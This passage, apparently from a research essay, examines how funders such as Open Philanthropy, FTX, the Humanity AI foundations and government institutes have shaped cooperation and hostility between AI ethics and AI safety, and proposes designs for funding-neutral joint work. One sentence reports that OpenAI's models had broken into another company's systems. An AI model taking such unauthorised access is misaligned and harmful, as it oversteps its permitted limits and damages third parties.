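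Governments can change what counts as acceptable research by renaming the institutes that do it. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

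The change in the US began before the institute was renamed. Wired reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the institute's parent agency, had sent its research partners a revised agreement. The agency had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners, and it asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

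The two governments gave researchers different incentives. Britain dropped bias as a focus but kept most of what safety researchers cared about. The American agreement removed the vocabulary of both fields. Zald and McCarthy expect this kind of shared threat to unite rivals. There is no good evidence yet that either change altered how the fields treated each other.

A funder's new name also does not necessarily mean that it funds different research. The British institute no longer has "safety" in its name, but its Alignment Project still funds work on making AI systems follow human intentions, which has been central to AI safety from the start.

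The evidence that researchers relabelled their work in response is anecdotal. One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that research on how people interact with computers might appeal more to safety researchers after "aesthetically changing" how it is presented. That shows a willingness to relabel work, but for other researchers rather than a government. The practice dates back to the beginning of the field. Ahmed cites a history in which the mathematician John McCarthy takes credit for coining the term "artificial intelligence" when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation.

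Counting grant titles could give better evidence. Canada can serve as a comparison because its institute kept "Safety" in its name. If the share of titles containing "security" rose from 10% to 25% among British AI researchers after February 2025, but only from 10% to 15% among Canadian ones, the extra 10 percentage points would be a first estimate of the effect of the British name change. Someone would then have to read the proposals to see whether the research had also changed.

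### Brand differentiation or sincere disagreement?

Most of the disagreement looks sincere. The best evidence is that both lines of research predate their large donors, who greatly expanded groups that already held strong views. MIRI was working on the dangers of superhuman machines more than a decade before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme, and its researchers did not need a rival in AI ethics to develop those ideas. Studies of discrimination by computer systems also began well before the Humanity AI foundations pooled their money.

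Early beliefs only partly explain what followed. Donors helped build separate training programmes, forums and prizes, and their preference for neglected problems gave applicants a reason to stress how their work differed from ethics. Both probably made it easier for researchers in the two fields to ignore each other. Some separation would have happened anyway, because the researchers had different training and doctoral supervisors passed on their own preferences.

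The case that funding causes hostility is much weaker. No researcher in this fieldwork admits to attacking the other field to win a grant, though few people would admit it, and some, like Sharp's nonprofits, might not recognise it in themselves. The documents are more informative because funders wrote them for applicants to act on. Neither the calls nor the published staff statements reward attacks on the other field, and lukeprog favours quiet work in his posts.

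Funders' private documents could change this judgement. Coefficient and the Humanity AI foundations hold rejected applications, reviewers' notes and successive drafts from the same groups. There would be a strong case that funders influence applicants if drafts became more dismissive of the other field after a conversation with programme staff, or if dismissive applications succeeded more often than equally good ones without the criticism. A foundation could give outside researchers confidential access to these files without publishing applicants' names.

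## Cases in which money arrived, disappeared or was disputed

Funders have not made their internal records public, so public disputes are the next best source of evidence on whether money causes hostility between the two fields. In several of these disputes, funding changed suddenly, so researchers can check whether the fields treated each other differently afterwards. However, something else usually changed in the same weeks, and each case involves only a few people or groups.

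### Google, Timnit Gebru and Geoffrey Hinton

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the 2018 study of face analysis, led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. They and several colleagues had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of ever larger language models, including their energy use and the prejudice they absorb from web text. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She set conditions and offered to discuss leaving if Google refused them. In December Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her. Google's head of AI argued that the paper had ignored relevant research. The FAccT conference published the paper in March 2021.

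This is a clear example of an influence effect, because an employer tried to control what its researchers published. But the conflict was between an ethics team and a company, and safety researchers had little to do with it.

The dispute also led FAccT to suspend Google's sponsorship in 2021 and led Luke Stark, who studies AI ethics at Western University in Canada, to turn down a $60,000 award from the company. Stark objected to Google before he turned down the award, so a lack of Google funding can't explain his objection.

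A year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. In November 2022 she published an essay in Wired that accused effective altruists and their billionaire donors of promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. The foundations knew when they backed her that she was famous for criticising powerful people in AI, and they also fund many technology groups that rarely mention AI safety. This suggests that they were supporting an established critic rather than paying for an attack on a rival field. Their money probably gave her the freedom to write such an essay, but there is no sign that it was her reason for writing it.

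Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the danger of machines more intelligent than people. When CNN asked him about Gebru, he said her concerns were less "existentially serious" than his. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, had helped organise staff protests at Google before leaving in 2019. She was among those who resented Hinton's silence when Gebru left Google in 2020. Hinton was retiring at 75 and was not competing with Gebru for a grant.

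Gebru and Hinton had worked for the same company, and both could criticise its technology more freely after they left. They did not become early allies, which suggests that a common employer and a common grievance are not enough to produce an alliance.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund's start and collapse are the closest thing to an accidental experiment on the effects of funding. The fund started in February 2022 with a plan to spend at least $100 million that year, and by September it had committed about $160 million to all its causes, including AI safety. Its staff resigned in November, the day before FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, filed for bankruptcy. Some grantees never received money they had planned around, and others returned money they had received. The Alignment Research Center, the safety nonprofit that METR grew out of, said it would return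 $1.25 million because the money belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

FTX's collapse in November 2022 left AI safety groups suddenly short of money. Nothing its grantees had said about AI ethics caused the collapse, so this was not a case of a funder dropping people whose behaviour it disliked. Zald and McCarthy's scarcity theory predicts that safety groups would then have become more hostile to rivals.

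Nothing published suggests that losing FTX money led AI ethics and AI safety researchers to attack each other. The prominent attack of November 2022 was an essay by Timnit Gebru, who had lost no FTX money. It came out 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy, when Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud had made effective altruist donors an obvious target. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same day, and it soon gave both fields far more to argue about. The funding shortage was also less severe than it looked, because Open Philanthropy invited groups that had lost money from FTX's Future Fund to apply to it instead.

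A proper test would compare safety researchers who had Future Fund grants with those who had Open Philanthropy grants, before and after FTX collapsed. ChatGPT affected both groups, so the comparison would largely control for it. The comparison would not control for shame. Researchers with FTX grants might have avoided public quarrels for a year to escape notice, which would hide any extra hostility that scarcity had caused.

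### The policy fellows of 2023

In October 2023 Politico published an accusation that safety money was crowding out ethics. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It said the network was pushing politicians to put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, which could squeeze out other worries and benefit the AI companies with ties to the network.

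Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy funding. In its defence, Horizon says it takes no positions on policy and that the offices hosting its fellows decide what they work on. Supporters of such schemes point out that Congress has few staff with technical training, regardless of what it wants to regulate.

These replies answer the charge that a donor gave orders, but not the weaker and more plausible charge that the selection of fellows affects what offices hear. If most applicants come from the safety community, an office that hires a fellow will hear more about extinction and less about welfare algorithms, even if Horizon never tells anyone what to say. A fellowship that drew mostly on FAccT authors would have the opposite effect.

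The first test of the crowding-out claim counted against it. President Biden signed an executive order on AI 17 days after the article appeared that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and also had sections on civil rights, workers and privacy. One document can't settle the matter, particularly since the White House wrote it and many of the fellows worked for Congress. A more informative test would compare the bills and hearing questions of offices that got a fellow with those of offices that asked for one but didn't get one.

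The article gave people in AI ethics a documented example of something they had long suspected. The two fields had done little joint work, and it's hard to find evidence that the article ended any of it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Two years later, OpenAI used subpoenas, or legal demands for documents, to find out who funded its critics. The company was restructuring to give its for-profit business more freedom, and Elon Musk was suing to stop it. As part of that lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had opposed the plan. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports at least seven recipients. Some were safety groups, such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute. Others were not, including Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses, and the San Francisco Foundation, a local charitable funder.

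OpenAI's demands went well beyond Musk. It asked the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, for the name of every donor and the amount and date of every gift. Encode's subpoena also covered all the group's documents about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the text reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. That post is by thezvi, a blogger sympathetic to the safety groups.

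OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary wanted to know whether the advocacy groups' backers owned stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. OpenAI had some reason to ask. One backer, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Another, Elon Musk, had funded the Future of Life Institute, and OpenAI accuses him of using intermediaries to run a smear campaign against the company.

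The scope of the subpoenas is much harder to defend. Michael Page, a litigator and former OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi, noted that three of the recipients had filed nothing in Musk's case. Like Encode, they had campaigned publicly against the restructuring. Page also said Encode had already disclosed the funding for its court brief in the brief itself. The judge who had allowed OpenAI to look into Musk's plans began to reconsider after seeing how much the company was asking for. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine and said lawyers normally narrow such requests through negotiation.

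Such a demand is expensive for a small group, even if the group hands over no documents. The Midas Project took in less than $75,000 the year before, so a $20,000 legal bill would have taken more than a quarter of its income. Free legal help saved Encode thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Field that every insurer he approached had refused to cover the group, at least one because of the dispute. Donors who value their privacy may also hesitate to fund a group if OpenAI's lawyers could obtain its donor list.

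Some support came from outside the safety community. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies and had not reported a subpoena, publicly condemned OpenAI's tactics. So did Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom thezvi describes as no friend to safety advocates. Most of the other defenders thezvi quotes were safety researchers or former OpenAI staff, and one, Joshua Achiam, headed OpenAI's own mission alignment team.

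Academic AI ethics centres do not appear to have responded with a joint defence. This is only weak evidence that they were indifferent, because a safety-minded blogger will mostly see and quote people in his own circle. None of the seven groups was an academic ethics centre, so safety groups had no occasion to defend one.

The cooperation also started before the subpoenas. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project had jointly released *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company. Johnston's group had also organised an open letter that asked OpenAI to explain its restructuring. The letter gathered more than 10,000 signatures, and Johnston says many of the civil society groups OpenAI had consulted joined it.

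Fortune describes two separate letters from these groups to California's attorney general within about two weeks in spring 2025. One came from nonprofits, foundations and labour groups, who wanted a fair price for the charity's assets. The other involved former OpenAI employees and argued that the plan threatened the company's nonprofit mission. Having a shared opponent seems to have led the groups to campaign separately at first and together only later.

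Encode has worked in both fields. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 as a youth campaign against a California measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, a classic AI ethics subject. It later worked on laws about catastrophic risk. Its contacts in both fields may explain its role in these coalitions better than any grant does.

The accusation behind the subpoenas had also changed since 2023. Politico's article suggested that billionaire money for safety helped leading AI companies. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reports that Kwon and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, alleged that some safety advocates served themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. OpenAI suspected the billionaires of wanting to damage it. Both accusations could be true of different donors, but the same few facts about who funds safety can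 evidently be used to support opposite charges.

OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, could now become a large funder of both fields. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that nonprofit leaders are uneasy about the foundation, partly because it shares all but one of its board members with the company and partly because of the subpoenas. Even if nobody threatens them, groups that hope for a grant from the foundation have a reason to stay out of the next campaign against OpenAI and to avoid defending those who join it.

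### Two letters about slowing down

The 2023 pause letter shows that two groups can want similar things and still fight. The Future of Life Institute published it in March, asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs, and also of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. Its sources included *Stochastic Parrots*.

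Gebru, Mitchell and the other listed authors on that paper replied with a hostile statement. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but said that fear of imaginary digital minds distracted from the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also objected to treating the speed of the race as the only choice, when companies were deciding what to build for profit.

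*Stochastic Parrots* had urged researchers to weigh the costs before building larger models, and Gebru had promoted "slow AI" in 2022, so she and her co-authors were not arguing for faster development. Some people with similar concerns did sign the pause letter, including Marc Rotenberg, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy works on human rights and AI. He then asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI.

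Funding may have made the reaction worse. The Musk Foundation was the institute's main donor, according to its entry in the EU's transparency register, and Musk signed the letter. But most of the reply was about which harms deserve attention and who causes them, and nearly all of it would still have applied if the institute had relied on small donations.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by staff of the leading AI companies, raised the same issue in milder terms. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It had 1,171 signatories in an early count and 1,386 by November. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and argues that it attracted so many signatories partly because it did not spell out the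 full threat to human survival.

That wording helped people sign for different reasons. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than a panicked response. Encode helped organise the letter less than a year after its dispute with OpenAI became public. OpenAI's chief scientist and Achiam both signed, so the subpoenas had evidently not prevented Encode from working with people at the company.

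One signatory, Laura Weidinger of Google, has a clear place in AI ethics. She led an influential classification of the risks of language models, which FAccT published in 2022. In her comment on the letter, she warned against "a mindless race" without governance, safety or technology that serves the public interest. She thus raised public benefit alongside control, which is roughly what critics of the 2023 letter had found missing.

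Outside the companies, AI ethics researchers do not seem to have published an organised response like the *Stochastic Parrots* statement. Their absence from the list of signatories is not evidence of their views, because only employees of frontier AI companies could sign the letter. The closest thing to the old criticism was an article on the left-wing news site Truthout, *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026). It criticises companies more than safety research, arguing that two seemingly opposed letters from the AI industry point towards the same future.

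The reception may have been quieter because the request was smaller and because the letter came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, so loss of control was no longer hypothetical. Some critics may also have decided that a letter from company staff did not deserve a reply. Funding is an unlikely explanation, since no known change in who paid ethics researchers coincided with the letter.

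### Letters that anyone could have signed

Other statements in autumn 2026 were open to a wider group. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compares *Pacing the Frontier* with three of them:

| Letter | Date | Signatories | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* | September 2026 | Over 200 academics, civil society representatives and evaluators | Conditions that make outside evaluation of AI companies credible |
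| *Trust Needs Evidence* | October 2026 | 141 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments | Shared standards for independent evaluation |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* | October 2026 | 84 academics, civil society organisations and technical experts, mostly from the global majority | Oversight based on human rights, with wider participation |

All four letters express concern about the pace of AI and call for independent oversight. Ethics researchers have argued for outside audits for years, and safety researchers want outsiders to test dangerous models, so both fields have reason to support the two evaluation letters. *Centering Human Rights* also connects the speed of development to inequality, which brings it close to what Gebru and her co-authors called for in 2023.

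Pielemeier found relatively few people who had signed more than one letter. He blames a lack of coordination, noting that separate organisers worked on the letters at about the same time. He directs the Global Network Initiative, which helps run the project behind *Centering Human Rights*, so he has an interest in more coordination. The overlap was also low partly because most academics and campaigners were not eligible to sign the employees' letter.

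The published categories group signatories by where they work, not by field. "Academics" could mean 50 safety researchers, 50 FAccT regulars or a mixture. A research assistant could match the names on the two evaluation letters to the FAccT proceedings and to safety papers in a few days, which would give the first decent count of how many people from each field signed.

Even a list with a good mix of signatories from both fields would be modest evidence of cooperation. Signing takes a minute and commits nobody to further work, and people may sign despite serious doubts, as Sawyer's comment shows. By Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's standard, a joint letter that leaves out the disagreements is closer to coexistence than to critical bridging.

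### What came before cooperation?

In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave £10 million for a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence. The centre brought people who worry about AI's long-term risks together with philosophers and social scientists who study its present effects. Two of its researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, published a paper in 2019 on how to bridge near-term and long-term concerns.

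| Case | Shared opponent | Shared funder | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Hinton | Google's control over what staff say, to some extent | Google, as employer | Resentment |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Companies racing to build larger models | None known | Confrontation, with a few signatures from both sides |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | OpenAI | None known | Separate letters, then joint campaigns |
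| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | None | AI companies, as employers | Some ethics support inside companies, little open reaction outside |
| Cambridge centre, from 2016 | None | Leverhulme Trust | Joint research |

Neither a shared opponent nor a shared funder is enough to make AI ethics and AI safety researchers cooperate. A shared opponent came before the joint campaigns of 2025, as Zald and McCarthy would expect, but did not unite the two groups in 2023. A shared funder came before joint research in Cambridge, but Gebru and Hinton both worked at Google without becoming allies. The Cambridge centre also shows that researchers can cooperate without a shared opponent.

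The difference between the requests may explain more. A labour group that wants a fair price for a charity's assets and a safety group that fears uncontrollable AI can both ask OpenAI to explain its restructuring without accepting each other's reasons. The pause letter's argument included a view of the danger, so anyone who signed seemed to endorse that view. In Cambridge, the funder paid for the two sets of interests to share an institution for years. It clearly also helped that the founders already wanted both kinds of work.

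These cases are also a biased sample, because most of them are known for the quarrel. Journalists write about fights, especially those involving a billionaire. Suppose ethics and safety groups have 200 dealings with each other, 100 of them with a billionaire's money behind one side, and 20 in each hundred turn hostile. Billionaire money then makes no difference to how often dealings turn hostile. But if the press reports half of the hostile cases with a billionaire and a tenth of those without, readers will hear of 10 with and 2 without, so billionaires will appear in 83% of the reported disputes.

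Peaceful cases are even easier to miss. The news rarely covers two researchers who share a foundation grant and write a paper together, or a safety group that loses its funding and carries on as before. A fairer study would select cases by funding before looking at outcomes. It could take every grant above $1 million that started or ended in a given year, in both fields, and compare how the recipients wrote about the other field in the two years before and after.

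## Designing spaces for joint work that no funder controls

The Leverhulme Trust paid for people with ethics and safety interests to share a Cambridge centre for years, and joint research followed. But a funder that can bring two groups together may also be able to decide what they study and publish. Judging whether a programme is the kind of funding-neutral space Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want requires looking at each of the funder's powers separately.

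### Six powers to check

An outsider can use six questions to check whether a funder sets the agenda, chooses the participants or can block results. Most programmes already have the documents needed to answer them.

| Question | Where to look | Sign of a funder's control |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the research problem? | The call for proposals and its earlier drafts | The funder wrote the topics or can strike one out |
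| Who chooses the participants? | Rules for appointing staff and committees | The funder nominates or approves people |
| Who reviews proposals? | The reviewers' names and employers | The funder's staff score proposals or can overrule the scores |
| Who controls data and models? | The access agreement | The funder can cut off access during a study |
| Who can delay publication? | The grant contract | The funder must approve drafts or has no deadline for comments |
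| Who can end the programme by leaving? | The accounts and the length of each commitment | One funder pays for most of it, a year at a time |

The questions about access and leaving go beyond the definition of a funding-neutral space, but a funder's control over either can undermine the other safeguards. A funder that controls the data can prevent a result before there is anything to publish. If a funder can end the programme by leaving, it may also get the topics and people it wants without any formal right to choose them, because the staff know the programme depends on it.

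One objection is that no money is neutral. A foundation that pays for AI research has chosen AI over other causes, such as malaria. Governments have interests too, as Britain showed when it dropped bias from its AI institute's focus. Even a programme with no outside money would favour researchers whose universities pay their salaries.

Funders do influence which causes get studied, as the objection says, but their control over the research can still be limited by degrees. A foundation that pays for five years of work on hospital AI has influenced what people study. If it can't pick the researchers or see the papers early, it has no way to suppress a finding about a hospital company it owns shares in. A right to comment on drafts for 30 days gives a funder less power than a right to comment without a deadline, and both give it less than a veto.

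A programme can also pass all six tests and still favour one field. If its independent reviewers all come from AI safety, ethics researchers will probably lose even though no funder has chosen the winners, so the programme needs separate rules on who sits on the review panel.

### How many funders are enough?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. If three funders pay 50%, 30% and 20% of a programme's budget, the index is

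0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

Dividing 1 by 0.38 gives about 2.6, so the programme is as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal funders.

Suppose this programme has $10 million a year and spends $2 million on staff and reviewing and $8 million on research. If the largest funder leaves, $5 million remains. Staff and reviewing still cost $2 million, so research money falls to $3 million, a cut of 62.5%. The two remaining funders now provide 60% and 40% of the budget. The index rises to 0.52, or about 1.9 equal funders, so the programme also depends more on its largest funder.

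The index can make a programme look safer than it is. If one funder pays 50% and nine others split the rest equally, the index is 0.28, equivalent to 3.6 equal funders, but the programme loses half its budget if the largest funder leaves. The largest share is therefore worth publishing alongside the index.

If the three original funders vote in proportion to their money and a decision needs more than half the votes, the largest can block any decision, though it can't pass one alone. Giving each funder one vote would remove that veto. A firewall would go further by keeping all three out of the decision. Long commitments that end in different years, or a reserve of $5 million, would give the programme at least a year to replace its largest funder.

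### An institute that regulators and car makers both pay for

The best-documented model comes from air pollution research. In the late 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the heads of vehicle companies wanted research on exhaust fumes that both could trust, so they founded the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in 1980. According to an HEI presentation, the head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of its board. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors to approve them.

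*HEI's Research and Review Processes* describes the institute's procedure. The Research Committee consults sponsors and others on a five-year plan, then invites applications on a chosen topic. A temporary panel judges the applications' scientific quality, the committee selects studies, and the board makes a final check. The committee oversees each study until the researchers hand in their report. A separate Review Committee, which took no part in choosing or overseeing the study, then writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, whether the findings are positive or negative.

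Separating the committees is sensible because people who chose a study and guided it for three years have a reason to defend it. Sponsors can still influence the general plan, so HEI is more neutral in judging results than in choosing topics.

HEI has published findings that were inconvenient for its industry sponsors. In the 1990s, the EPA based new air quality standards partly on two studies that linked fine particles to deaths, and industry groups and lawmakers questioned whether the studies were reliable. According to *HEI Annual Report 2025*, HEI had independent researchers reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the original findings. An earlier HEI study found possible harm from carbon monoxide at levels below the limits at the time. HEI credits that study with prompting car makers to develop cleaner exhaust technology.

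Most of this evidence comes from HEI's own reports. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, an outside assessment for the US Congress, examined in 1986 whether the institute had reduced disputes over technical issues, among other things. But HEI had completed only four of its 49 projects by then, too few to judge its long-term success.

HEI probably also benefits from having sponsors with opposed interests. A regulator and the companies it regulates will each notice if the institute starts to favour the other. Two foundations that agree about AI would not watch each other in that way, even if they copied every rule. The closest equivalent for ethics and safety would be a fund that Coefficient Giving and the Humanity AI foundations paid for equally. (Coefficient already supports HEI's international work, so it has some experience of giving money under these rules.)

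HEI's accounts also provide a real test of concentration. The table uses the figures in *Annual Report 2024*.

| Source of HEI's revenue | Year to June 2023 | Year to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants and contracts | $9.53 million (64%) | $6.69 million (52%) |
| Industry | $5.30 million (35%) | $5.27 million (41%) |
| Other | $0.15 million (1%) | $1.01 million (8%) |

If industry counts as one funder, HEI had the equivalent of 1.9 equal funders in 2023 and 2.3 in 2024. If the industry money is instead split equally among 24 vehicle and engine makers, the 2024 figure is 3.6. The lower figure is better for this purpose because the companies have similar interests in what HEI finds.

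If the EPA left, HEI would shrink and depend mainly on industry. Without EPA money, its 2024 revenue would have covered 41% of its spending, and 84% of that revenue would have come from industry. Its reserves without donor restrictions would have paid for less than seven weeks of spending. HEI's credibility depends on balanced funding, and it would have lost that balance even with the same rules and committees.

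This could happen. In July 2025, Reilly reported in *EPA Research Cuts Stoke Fears Over Scientific Independence* (2025) that the EPA's head had confirmed plans to dissolve its Office of Research and Development, which the institute's *HEI Sponsors* page lists as a funder. HEI spent $1.90 million of federal awards in the year to June 2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 379806* (2026). That figure is consistent with a decline in EPA support, but it doesn't prove that support fell by the difference, because spending and revenue are different measures. HEI still listed the EPA as a sponsor in its 2025 report and published eight research reports from its main programme that year.

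### Independence by permission

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study had strong protections against company influence on its papers. Facebook, now Meta, invited professors Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to lead a team of outside academics, and the two professors chose the other members. The academics took no money from the company. They registered their analyses before they saw the results and had the final say over the papers' content. Meta could object to a draft only on privacy or legal grounds.

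The project's weak point was data, because Meta's employees handled the raw data and the academics could ask only for information they knew the company had. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project for years, praised the studies as rigorous. But he concluded that the project should not be a model for later work between companies and academics, because the academics were independent only within limits that Meta had set.

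A later dispute supports his concern. One experiment replaced Facebook's usual ranked feed with a chronological one for three months and found no significant effect on political polarisation. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking algorithm during the study, which reduced how much untrustworthy news people saw. The comparison group therefore saw Facebook's normal feed for only part of the study. This changes what the results mean, even if Meta did not intend to affect them.

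AI research has the same problem when a company updates a model halfway through a study. A contract could require the company to keep one version available until the study ends and to log any change to the filters around it. The researchers would still depend on the company to honor the contract, but they could at least show if it didn't.

### Pooled funds for AI research

A pooled fund can protect researchers from a single donor's influence, but much depends on who runs it. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The companies and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, paid into it. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the grants, which kept some distance between the companies and the researchers. When Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum took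 over the fund. The same companies may now both fund the research and oversee the body that awards the money, so any remaining separation between them and the researchers has to come from the fund's internal rules.

The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in 2025, mixes state, company and philanthropic money. It started with £15 million from a group that included Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI added £5.6 million in early 2026, when the total reached £27 million, and said it would have no influence over which projects won funding. The project could probably survive losing OpenAI's share, about 21% of its money, but not losing the institute that runs it. Keeping the companies out of project selection limits their control, but the government still sets the institute's purpose.

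On the ethics side, more than a dozen foundations have supported the European AI & Society Fund, which started in 2020. It mainly pays civil society groups to influence AI policy rather than researchers to write papers. Having so many donors makes the fund less vulnerable if one leaves. But the foundations help steer it, so donors still have control, although they share it.

Several donors can share the funding of a pool and still choose its main participants themselves. An earlier pool, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, began in 2017 with $27 million from five donors. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network promised $10 million each, the Knight Foundation $5 million, and two others $1 million each. That gives an index of 0.31, or 3.2 equal funders, so it was less concentrated than the three-funder example. Yet the donors named Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the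 MIT Media Lab as its main institutions from the start, so they made the most important choice of participants before any open competition. They may have had few alternatives, since the funders recalled in Knight Foundation's *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (2022) that AI ethics was a nascent field when they created the initiative.

None of these funds appears to combine the main donors of both fields on equal terms. Each could support joint work, but a researcher who wanted to satisfy both sets of donors would still have to apply twice.

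### Research outside company funding

Some ethics researchers think companies should be kept out altogether. In *AI Ethics Are in Danger. Funding Independent Research Could Help*, Baker and Hanna call for organisations that have no corporate profit motive, respect the communities they work with, include them in the research and pay them. Hanna is research director at DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021) describes a space where researchers around the world can set the agenda and root their work in their own communities.

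One advantage of this design is that people affected by a technology can help decide what to study. A company that sells welfare software might pay for a study of its error rate, while people whose benefits it stopped might ask why nobody answered the phone when they appealed. Paying participants for their time also makes it more likely that people with low incomes can take part. According to Communications of the ACM, DAIR wants to support technology that benefits communities as well as expose harm.

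The design does less to prevent dependence on funders. Biometric Update's *Big tech control over AI research* names the MacArthur and Ford foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations as DAIR's backers, and the MacArthur Foundation confirms its support. These funders have different interests from Google, but an institute that relies on four of them could struggle if one or two changed priorities. Avoiding company money also doesn't give an institute access to company systems. DAIR's purpose is to counter the influence of big technology companies, so safety researchers who work for those companies are unlikely to see it as neutral ground.

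Benkler (2019), in *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, instead wants public money for independent research, subject to peer review and open to inspection by civil society. He also wants governments to insist that companies share enough data to be held accountable. His plan covers access to company data, which Baker and Hanna's organisations would have to negotiate for themselves. But it relies on governments, which can rename institutes and drop topics. It also needs protection against the problem Holman and Bruner identified, in which public funders reward labs that private money has already made productive. Combining the two proposals seems better than either alone. There would be a legal right to data, and several public and charitable funders would pay the researchers who use it.

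### Conferences and public programmes

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) was set up to include both AI ethics and AI safety, and held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it as a recent effort to build a community that knows both fields. Roytburg and Miller addressed their study to IASEAI's members and called for shared research programmes and venues.

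Having both "safe" and "ethical" in an organization's name does not show that the two fields have an equal say. The same six questions apply to a conference, with "participants" meaning the programme committee and invited speakers. For instance, a donor that pays for student travel could influence who attends without affecting which papers are selected. To judge IASEAI, one would want to know what share of its budget comes from each donor and what the people who choose its speakers have published. A simple way to test its programme would be to count the sessions in which speakers from both fields responded to each other. A morning on fairness followed by an afternoon on loss of control would be compartmentalized coexistence, even if the two fields were equally represented.

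FAccT has more experience with sponsors. It accepted a paper that attacked sponsorship, which is good evidence that sponsors did not control its reviewers. But rules about sponsorship money cover only part of a company's possible influence, because company employees also review papers and sit on committees. Excluding them all would remove a lot of expertise, so it would be more proportionate to limit how many committee members can come from one employer, whether or not it is a sponsor.

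Britain's BRAID programme, short for Bridging Responsible AI Divides, is one of the largest public attempts to connect groups that work on responsible AI. The Arts and Humanities Research Council is paying £15.9 million for it from 2022 to 2028, or about £2.65 million a year. The University of Edinburgh runs it with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. The programme mainly connects the arts and humanities with industry, policymakers and other academics, so the divides it addresses only partly overlap with the one between AI ethics and AI safety.

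BRAID has a Herfindahl index of 1 because one council pays for it, and that council's 2022 funding call set its theme. By those tests it is far from neutral. Yet its researchers have criticised the government that ultimately pays them. *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025) objects to the narrower mission of Britain's AI institute and counts Britain among the governments that refused to sign a statement calling for inclusive and ethical AI at the 2025 Paris summit. A six-year commitment through a research council, at some distance from ministers, seems to have left the researchers free to say this. One report can't show that nobody on the programme holds back, but it suggests that secure money from one source can leave researchers freer than insecure money from several.

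Tollon and Vallor also warn that "responsible AI" can become a cover for bad practice. From 2017, the term spread as a label for company research, and firms could define it narrowly enough to suit themselves. A joint programme could use "bridging" in the same way.

### Panels, co-authors and written disagreement

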